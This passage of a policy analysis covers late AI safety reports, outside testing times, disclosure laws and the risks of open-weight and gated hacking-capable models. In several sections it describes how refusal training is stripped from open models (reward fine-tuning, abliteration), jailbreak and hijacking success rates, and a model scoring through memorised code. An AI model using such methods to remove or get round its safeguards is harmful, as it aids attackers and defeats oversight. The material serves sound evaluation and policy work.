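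Some rough, invented numbers show how much these alternatives matter. Suppose an outsider in mid-2022 thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and sees that it offers no chatbot. If every careful company and nine in ten careless ones would have offered none by then, the chance that this one is careful rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. In March 2023 the outsider learns that the company had a working model all along. If half of careful companies would have held such a model back, and three in ten careless ones would have done so for business reasons, the chance is now about 63 per cent. If the outsider could rule out most of the business reasons, so that only one careless company in ten would have waited, the chance would be 83 per cent. In this example, the outsider learns most from evidence that the company could have launched and chose not to.

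The record contains a little evidence of this sort. OpenAI's reported alarm suggests that Claude was good enough to compete. But if Anthropic was holding Claude back only for fear of starting a race, it had no reason to wait after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, and it still took more than three months to launch Claude. The delay is weak evidence, because it could mean either that Anthropic's product was unfinished or that the company had deliberately put off building one.

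The delay also left people unsure what Anthropic would do next. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an online discussion after the company released Claude 3 Opus, participants argued over whether Anthropic had broken an understanding that it would not advance the state of the art. One participant wrote that an investor said Amodei had made him such a commitment, and that people working on AI safety had formed a similar impression from senior staff, though nobody had quotations. The same participant did not think Anthropic had violated its deployment commitments. Without a public text, no one could show that the company had broken its word, so the assurances did little to constrain it.

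The delay was not necessarily careless. Anthropic could still release the model later, and if Amodei's account is right, it gave up a great deal to give other people a few more months. But the case for the delay rests mainly on trust in Anthropic, and the company could have provided evidence with little effort and without alerting its rivals. In the spring of 2022, it could have given an independent body a sealed, dated memorandum recording how well the model worked, whether the company had the computing power to offer it, why it was waiting, and what would end the wait. The body could have checked the first two points at the time and published the memorandum when Claude came out.

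## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: models released before their safety reports

Outsiders had to guess why Anthropic withheld a model in 2022. In 2025, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each released its most capable model to the public and published nothing about the safety tests for weeks, although both had promised governments that they would report on such tests. Outsiders again had to guess, but both companies eventually published a report, so outsiders can compare what they suspected at launch with what the companies later disclosed.

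### Two launches and two late reports

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the public | 25 March 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| First model card | 16 April, 22 days later | Dated 20 August, 42 days later |
| First results on dangerous abilities | By 9 May, at most 45 days after launch | In the same card |
| The developer's explanation | It had tested the model, and a full report would follow the general release | None when Fortune asked |

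Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of other models by "meaningful margins". Its announcement did not contain the word "safety", as the newsletter Transformer pointed out that week in *Google breaks its promises*. In July 2023 Google had told the White House that it would publish a report on every major public model that surpassed the existing best. The reports would include tests for dangerous abilities, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and xAI promised to publish what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks. On 2 April 2025 a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025).

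The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was six pages long. It compared the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on automated tests, in which, for example, violations of Google's content rules in text fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google said it had also run evaluations under its safety framework, which cover help with biological weapons, hacking and similar dangers. It gave no results from these evaluations, although critics wanted to see those most.

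Google included those results in a longer version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May. The model had reached none of the company's capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels". But in hacking it had reached an alert threshold, which Google sets well below the critical level as an early warning. The model solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones in a new test of cyberattack skills. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and said it would test more often and speed up work on its protections.

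xAI launched Grok 4 with an hour-long demonstration. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted that Musk and his team did not mention the previous day's scandal, in which Grok had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". There was no model card. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company did not answer when Fortune asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

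xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contained information that would have been useful six weeks earlier. On a test about solving problems in laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4 answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly through the API and 71 per cent in the consumer app. Human experts answered 22 per cent correctly. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern and said that it had installed filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons.

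### Lawmakers and rivals protest

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, published the letter. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every outside tester and the exact dates of testing.

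Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. In April, it had left the question about AISI unanswered. Google still gave no dates, so its reply does not show whether AISI had access to the model before its public release.

The best-known criticism of xAI came from its competitors. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch of Grok 4 without documentation "reckless". Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" in a post quoted by Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*, and disclosed that he worked for a competitor. Their employers gain if customers distrust Grok, but anyone could confirm that xAI had published no card. Barak did overstate how reliably the rest of the industry publishes cards. Futurism's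 *Ring The Alarm* reports that he named Google DeepMind among the developers that customarily do so, three months after it published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card late. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release.

Microsoft's *Grok 4* page, which advertises the model to the company's cloud customers, is harder to dismiss. In Microsoft's tests, Grok 4 had a higher risk of producing harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests than the other models Microsoft evaluated and offered in the same service. Microsoft is not entirely neutral, because it is a major investor in OpenAI, but it was warning customers about a product it wanted to sell them.

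### Three explanations for a missing report

When a developer releases a model without a safety report, it may have run no tests, or it may have run them and kept the results private. It may also consider the release an experiment that doesn't need a report yet. Outsiders cannot tell on launch day which explanation is true. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suspected Google had not finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro when it released the model. He also said Google might have finished testing but decided to publish the results only once all its users had the model.

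Judging by its later documents, Google probably ran some tests before releasing the model. In the April card, it described pre-release evaluations and deliberate attacks on the model, and said that an internal council had reviewed test data and made the release decisions. This is Google's own account, but it is specific enough that former staff could contradict it if it were false.

Google's labels for the March model explain part of the delay. The company called it "experimental" and then a "preview", and planned to publish a full technical report only once per model family, after the general release. Such a label reduces risk only if it limits who can use the model or what they can do with it. There were some limits on use, but Google was also making the model widely available to American college students. OpenAI used a different label that spring to justify publishing no safety report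 for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model".

It is less clear whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities before launch. In the May card, Google wrote that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google sets each alert threshold low enough that, if one model stays below it, no model built before the next round of tests should reach the critical level. By that reasoning, Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro without waiting for new results.

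The prediction proved correct, since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking but stayed below the critical level. But the method assumes that abilities grow gradually. Google's policy also calls for new tests after an exceptional jump in capability, and its advertising gave some reason to suspect such a jump. Outsiders also could not easily check the Gemini 2.0 results. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) quotes the critic Thomas Woodside, who pointed out that Google's last report on dangerous-capability tests dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced that February.

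The May card gives no test dates for its results, and Google had recalculated some of them with newer versions of the tests. In the April card, Google wrote that the evaluations took place "prior to release". The corresponding sentence in the May card omits those words, perhaps only because that card also covered a later version of the model. The two cards therefore support the claim that Google tested the model before launch and withheld the results, but they do not show that the dangerous-capability results existed on 25 March.

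Hendrycks's statement also suggests that xAI ran tests on Grok 4 that it did not publish. xAI did not present the launch as an experiment. Its card is weak evidence about the protections in place on 9 July, because it describes the service available in August. The low rates of harmful answers depend partly on standing instructions that tell the model what to refuse, and xAI changed the model's instructions after launch. It did so after finding that Grok 4 searched the web when asked for its surname and answered "MechaHitler", and that it looked up what Musk or the company had said when asked for its opinion.

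The critic ailabwatch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI relied on safeguards it had not seriously tried to break. xAI's model card does include jailbreak tests, with harmful answers in at most 1 per cent of cases, but it gives few details about the attacks. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticises Google for giving almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI for not explaining what its filters were or how well they worked.

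### What a late report proves

A developer that publishes a safety report late breaks a promise, but the delay does not make the model more dangerous if the developer finished the tests before release and acted on the results. This is essentially Google's defence. But if an internal council reviewed the results before 25 March, Google could have published a summary that day, so better testing would weaken its excuse for the delay. If the dangerous-capability results were published in May because the tests were not finished until then, Google released the model without knowing what they would show.

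If the reports had come out with the models, companies that defend computer networks could have used the hacking results in March, and specialists in biological weapons could have seen Grok 4's virology score and examined its filters in July.

The evidence shows that Google reported carelessly and makes it reasonable to suspect that it also acted carelessly. The case against xAI is stronger, mainly because of evidence other than its late model card. One ordinary question was enough to reveal the surname fault, which involved the same word that had caused a scandal the day before launch. Microsoft's test results also support this case. In xAI's favour, it hosted the model on its own servers, so it could correct the fault soon after launch.

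### How long outside testers get

Neither company disclosed how long outsiders had to test these two models before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times given in other system cards and testers' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked only some of the entries, so the list is only a guide. METR, a research group that measures how well models work on their own, appears in it most often.

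| Model | Outside tester | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
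| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with first access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Developers never disclosed how much time outside testers had with many other models. Most of the table's entries are from OpenAI and Anthropic because they publish these figures, so the table is not evidence that they give testers less time than Google or xAI do. Testers may also receive an earlier version than the public does, and may spend much less than a week working during a week of access.

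A tester given too little time may have nothing to report. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Anthropic disclosed the refusal. A system card that only named Apollo as a tester would have been misleading.

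Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that adequate testing depends on access to the model, information about it and time. They describe three levels:

- With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, and the developer tells them little else. This may be enough for a minor update.
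- With grey-box access, testers also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and receive substantial information about its training, safeguards and earlier tests. This suits a model with a significant jump in ability.
- With white-box access, testers can examine all the internal workings and fine-tune the model. This suits the largest jumps, or cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

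Under that scheme, a model that Google advertised as clearly ahead of its rivals required at least grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access could leak trade secrets and take up the developer's staff time, but they think secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person can mostly solve these problems.

Testing time matters partly because a model may succeed at a dangerous task only occasionally. Suppose it succeeds once in 50 attempts on average. A tester with time for 20 attempts has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no successes, and might wrongly report that the model lacks the ability. With 200 attempts, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. No period in the table is clearly that long. METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks,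 or about 15 business days, and it is unclear whether its access continued until the release.

### What the law now requires at release

Google and xAI had made voluntary promises, and nobody could fine them for publishing late. Since then California and the European Union have introduced binding rules, and New York's will follow in January 2027.

| Rule | What the developer must publish | What can stay out of public view |
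|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | By the time of release, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside testers | Summaries of the risks from internal deployment, which go to a state office, and details that the developer has legal grounds to redact |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Under the code, a summary of its safety framework and model report, where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks | The full model report, which normally goes to the EU's AI Office by the time of release |
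| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework and a report at release, much as in California | Reports of safety incidents, which go to the state within 72 hours, and redacted details |

SB 53 applies these duties to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A catastrophic risk is roughly the danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

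Under this law a developer can no longer finish its tests, launch the model and publish the results weeks later. Calling the release a preview would not normally help, because a model counts as deployed once third parties can use it. The law makes an exception for access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer might claim that exception for an experimental release, but the claim would be difficult to defend for a product it advertises to the public. The law sets no minimum testing time and does not require the dates that the British parliamentarians asked for, so a developer that rushes its tests can still comply by publishing its report on time.

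The European rules give the regulator more information than the public. A developer that follows the code explains to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, and usually has to bring in independent testers. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding. Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test, restrict or recall models, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers help the public only indirectly, because the published summary may still not say how long AISI had access to a model.

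### Were the 2026 reports on time?

xAI began to report more regularly after Grok 4. It issued xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) carries the date 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect.

Release timing is still hard to verify in 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes the model as already available in the company's apps but gives no launch date. The card gives more detail about outside testing than the Grok 4 card did. xAI reports that third parties tested an early version for harmful answers and deceptive behaviour, but does not name them or say how long they had access.

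The card also shows why a published report still needs careful reading. In one test, Grok 4.20 complied with 30 per cent of malicious multi-step tasks, compared with 14 per cent in the Grok 4 card. Instructions hidden in the material it was working on hijacked it 33 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Grok 4. xAI printed the older model's scores beside the new ones for several other tests, but not for these two. The set-ups may have differed, because xAI tested Grok 4 with protective standing instructions. Without an explanation, the figures are hard to reconcile with xAI's conclusion that the new model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier ones.

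xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, ranked the model first of three in a test of exploiting known software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received a score of zero because it had refused the tasks. Six days later, in a revised version of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company took a score of 78 per cent for Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's own report, which was still below Grok 4.5's 80 per cent. It also added Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which both scored about 84 per cent, so Grok 4.5 fell to third. The correction matters for judging marginal risk, since it shows that two other developers had models with slightly more of this ability. The revision also introduced what looks like a copying error: the scores for a web-search test are identical to those for an unrelated test on databases. Neither version has a section on outside testing.

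Google's record is difficult to check for a different reason. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the company's reports in one place, but for many models it shows only when Google last updated the card. A card updated in September may have first appeared on launch day or a month later, so readers can't tell from the list whether Google's 2026 reports were on time. Updates can also hide how little a card first contained. Google's address for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card now leads to the May version, which has pages of dangerous-capability results, while the thin April original can be found in copies elsewhere. Both companies could remove the doubt by printing the launch date, the date of first publication and the dates of the main tests on every card.

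## gpt-oss, DeepSeek and GLM: publishing weights that cannot be recalled

When Grok 4 gave embarrassing answers in July 2025, xAI changed the model's instructions on its own servers, and the correction reached every user. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot correct the copies that other people run. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in two sizes. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.AI also publish the weights of their leading models. Z.AI, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019, calls its models GLM.

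### What the developer gives up

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor, filter or withdraw the model. The released model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). They can reward the model for complying with harmful requests until it stops refusing. A quicker method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies refusals and suppresses it.

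### What users gain

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patients' records stay on site. A laboratory can keep the same version for years and repeat its experiments, while a hosted model may change or disappear. Businesses can adapt the model to their work without depending on one supplier's prices and rules. AISI lists these benefits alongside the risks, and its staff need open weights for some of their safety research.

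Competition also lowers prices, which benefits attackers as well as other users. AISI estimated that one long run of a simulated cyberattack costs $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to check a model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model and tested it on its own servers. CAISI did not need an invitation from Z.ai, and Z.ai could not limit the testing to a few days before launch.

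Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for other developers, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, considers this overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

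### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the larger version for harmful work. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

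The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers taught gpt-oss to search the web while it worked and gave it specialist questions. They also had another model, o3, insert errors into laboratory procedures so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text, and they blocked websites that contained the solutions.

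The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged below "High", the capability threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared the biology version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen 3).

| Test | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
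|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
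| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the results to assess whether an attacker could train the model to the High threshold in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well, on most of the biology tests. This question leaves more room for judgement than the first because "significantly" has no fixed size, whereas OpenAI had already set the High threshold.

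The hacking version barely improved with training. Removing refusals didn't help because the original model had never refused these tasks. The hacking version failed mostly for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach. This is reassuring only for now, because developers work hard to fix these weaknesses, and a later model could become a much better hacker without any malicious training.

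### What the test could not cover

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more capability out of the model than they did. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, did not let several copies of the model divide up the work, and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

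The researchers trained only their own model, gpt-oss, for harm and not the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what the rivals could do. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so the error is on the side of caution. A harder problem is that the test used 2025 methods, and the weights will still exist in 2030, when someone may know a better way to train them for harm.

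The safety margin in biology was also narrow. OpenAI judged o3, released in April 2025, to be below High, but by July it was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The test is still the best example here of how to measure danger before an irreversible release, because OpenAI tried to build the version that a skilled attacker would want and reported where it fell short.

### What the institutes found in GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

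Z.AI published much less about safety when it released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It advertised the model's coding scores but reported no results for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, all of which CAISI tested. In hijacking, hidden instructions in an email or document take control of the model.

GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks (exploits) from known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

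GLM-5.2's safeguards worked only against obvious misuse. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to the model, which refused most of them, even with well-known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI tested. But none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. CAISI did not remove the model's refusals, so the safeguard results show only what someone could get by typing requests.

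AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again. On the short tasks, DeepSeek's model matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulations had no defenders, so success does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

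### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's warning

Z.AI took more care with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It trained the model specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and at first gave access only to selected security partners. This time it published hacking scores, including 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, where GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the partners evaluated the model for two weeks before Z.AI released the weights to everyone.

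On 29 September Anthropic warned that attackers now had a model comparable to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build exploits and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be chance.

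Anthropic sells access to competing models and benefits if customers distrust open ones. It also reported that the same techniques failed against Claude, so its warning is partly an advertisement. But the central claim has independent support. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was the firm's strongest result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

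Irregular also found a reason to doubt high scores for finding flaws. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had used memorised knowledge of the original code. A model that has memorised the correct version can find an inserted error by comparison, but it cannot do this with code that is new to it. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models.

Blanco also reports an objection from Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.AI released the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but weaker evidence against slower harm, because private copies leave little trace, as with GPT-2, and victims often cannot tell which tools an attacker used.

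### Marginal risk, step by step

The six steps in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* help to separate what GLM-5.3 added from what attackers could already do.

1. Specify the threat. A criminal group with some technical skill downloads GLM-5.3 and uses it to turn known flaws into attacks on organisations that are slow to update their software.

2. Describe the existing risk. The group could already hire a specialist, try to trick a hosted model or download GLM-5.2, which had some skill at building exploits.

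3. Describe the existing defences. Software makers issue repairs, companies watch their networks for intruders, and the hosts of closed models block suspicious accounts. Account bans are useless against a private copy.

4. Present evidence of the added risk. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave GLM-5.3 security repairs for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. To isolate what GLM-5.3 added, one would need to repeat the experiment with GLM-5.2.

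5. Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against. A browser maker can shorten the time between publishing a repair and sending it to users. A hospital with old equipment may need months to install one.

6. State the uncertainties. Many tests had no active defenders, and some scores may reflect memorised code. It is also unclear how many criminals lacked a working exploit and how many lacked something else, such as a safe way to collect a ransom.

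The evidence points to a real increase in risk, but its size is not yet known. Applying the same steps to gpt-oss gives a more reassuring result on hacking, because even the specially trained version could not complete a simulated attack without hints. Its added risk in biology was small because other open models were already nearly as capable.

### When small increases add up

When each new open model is compared only with the best one already released, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous level. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous biology knowledge, and specialists consider 60 dangerous. If five developers each release a model that scores four points more than the last, the fifth model scores 60.

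Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering absolute risk. OpenAI did so when it asked whether gpt-oss could reach the High threshold, regardless of what other open models could do. A fixed limit like this would stop the fifth release in the example, even though its marginal risk is no larger than the first one's.

Developers could also keep the baseline fixed by comparing every new model with what people could download in August 2025. By that measure, hacking ability has increased a lot. In OpenAI's tests that month, no model, open or closed, completed a simulated network attack without hints. A year later, GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's scenarios. The tests differ, so nobody can calculate the exact increase, but a comparison with the previous month's best open model would have shown little of it.

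However, the marginal comparison still shows how little a single developer achieves by holding back once people can download an equally capable model. A fixed limit therefore works poorly when only some developers accept it. If one developer publishes a model that exceeds the limit, everyone can get it, and the other developers can then argue that their own restraint is pointless.

### How far behind are open models?

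The lead that closed models hold over open-weight ones gives defenders time to prepare. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Most estimates of the lag in hacking alone are somewhat longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives a later one by CAISI for GLM-5.3.

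| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

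AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. It warned in July that open models might not soon match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 roughly matched that jump by August on Anthropic's exploit test. Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 is still well behind the newest closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

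An average lag can mislead defenders, because an attacker may need only one skill. A model that is seven months behind across all hacking tasks may be only four months behind at building exploits.

### What a delay buys

Gated access is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits that excluded people lose. In hacking, much of the benefit of gating comes from defenders repairing flaws before attackers get an equally good model. The following example uses the lag of four to seven months, but the other figures are invented.

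Suppose a developer spends $20 million setting up a gate for a new hacking model, and each month of restriction costs excluded users $3 million in useful work. Suppose also that one in every hundred repaired flaws would otherwise have led to an attack costing $500,000, so each repair prevents an average of $5,000 in harm. The gate's benefit comes only from repairs that defenders would not have finished in time without it.

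| | Open equivalent after 4 months | Open equivalent after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the gate | $32 million | $41 million |
| Extra repairs needed to cover it | 6,400 | 8,200 |
| Repairs needed per month | 1,600 | About 1,170 |
| Repairs needed per month if users take a month to install them | About 2,130 | About 1,370 |

The last row matters because a repair protects only the people who install it. The Firefox experiment showed that attackers can use a published repair to work out how to exploit the flaw. If installation takes a month, repairs finished less than a month before the open model arrives come too late.

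A longer delay lowers the monthly target because it spreads the set-up cost over more months. If the gate cost nothing to set up, defenders would need 600 repairs a month whether the delay lasted four months or seven.

For comparison, Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 flaws through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's gated programme for Mythos Preview. With exactly 10,000 flaws, defenders would have to repair 64 per cent to break even in the four-month case and 82 per cent in the seven-month case. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of the gate's value unless the developer also reports how many repairs users have installed.

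The result also depends heavily on how much harm each repair prevents. Attackers with a different model might have found only half of the flaws that defenders repair. The average repair would then prevent $2,500 in harm, and defenders would need 3,200 repairs a month in the four-month case, or 12,800 in total.

Z.AI's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 was probably too short to help many users in this way. At 1,600 repairs a month, defenders could have finished about 740 before Z.AI released the weights. If users needed a month to install each repair, they would have installed none of the 740 before the release.

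## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: withheld from the public and given to selected defenders

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it did not plan to make the model generally available and set no end date for restricting access. Z.AI, by contrast, gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before everyone could download it. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, only as a hosted service, to find and repair flaws in important software.

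### What Anthropic said the model could do

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine remotely, had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

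*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it work alone. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The larger change was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test was easier than attacking a real browser because the researchers had removed several defences, including the layer that confines a web page's code. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning, which suggests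 that beginners could now do what used to require an expert.

The model's hacking skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking, so other developers were likely to produce models with the same skill while pursuing ordinary commercial goals.

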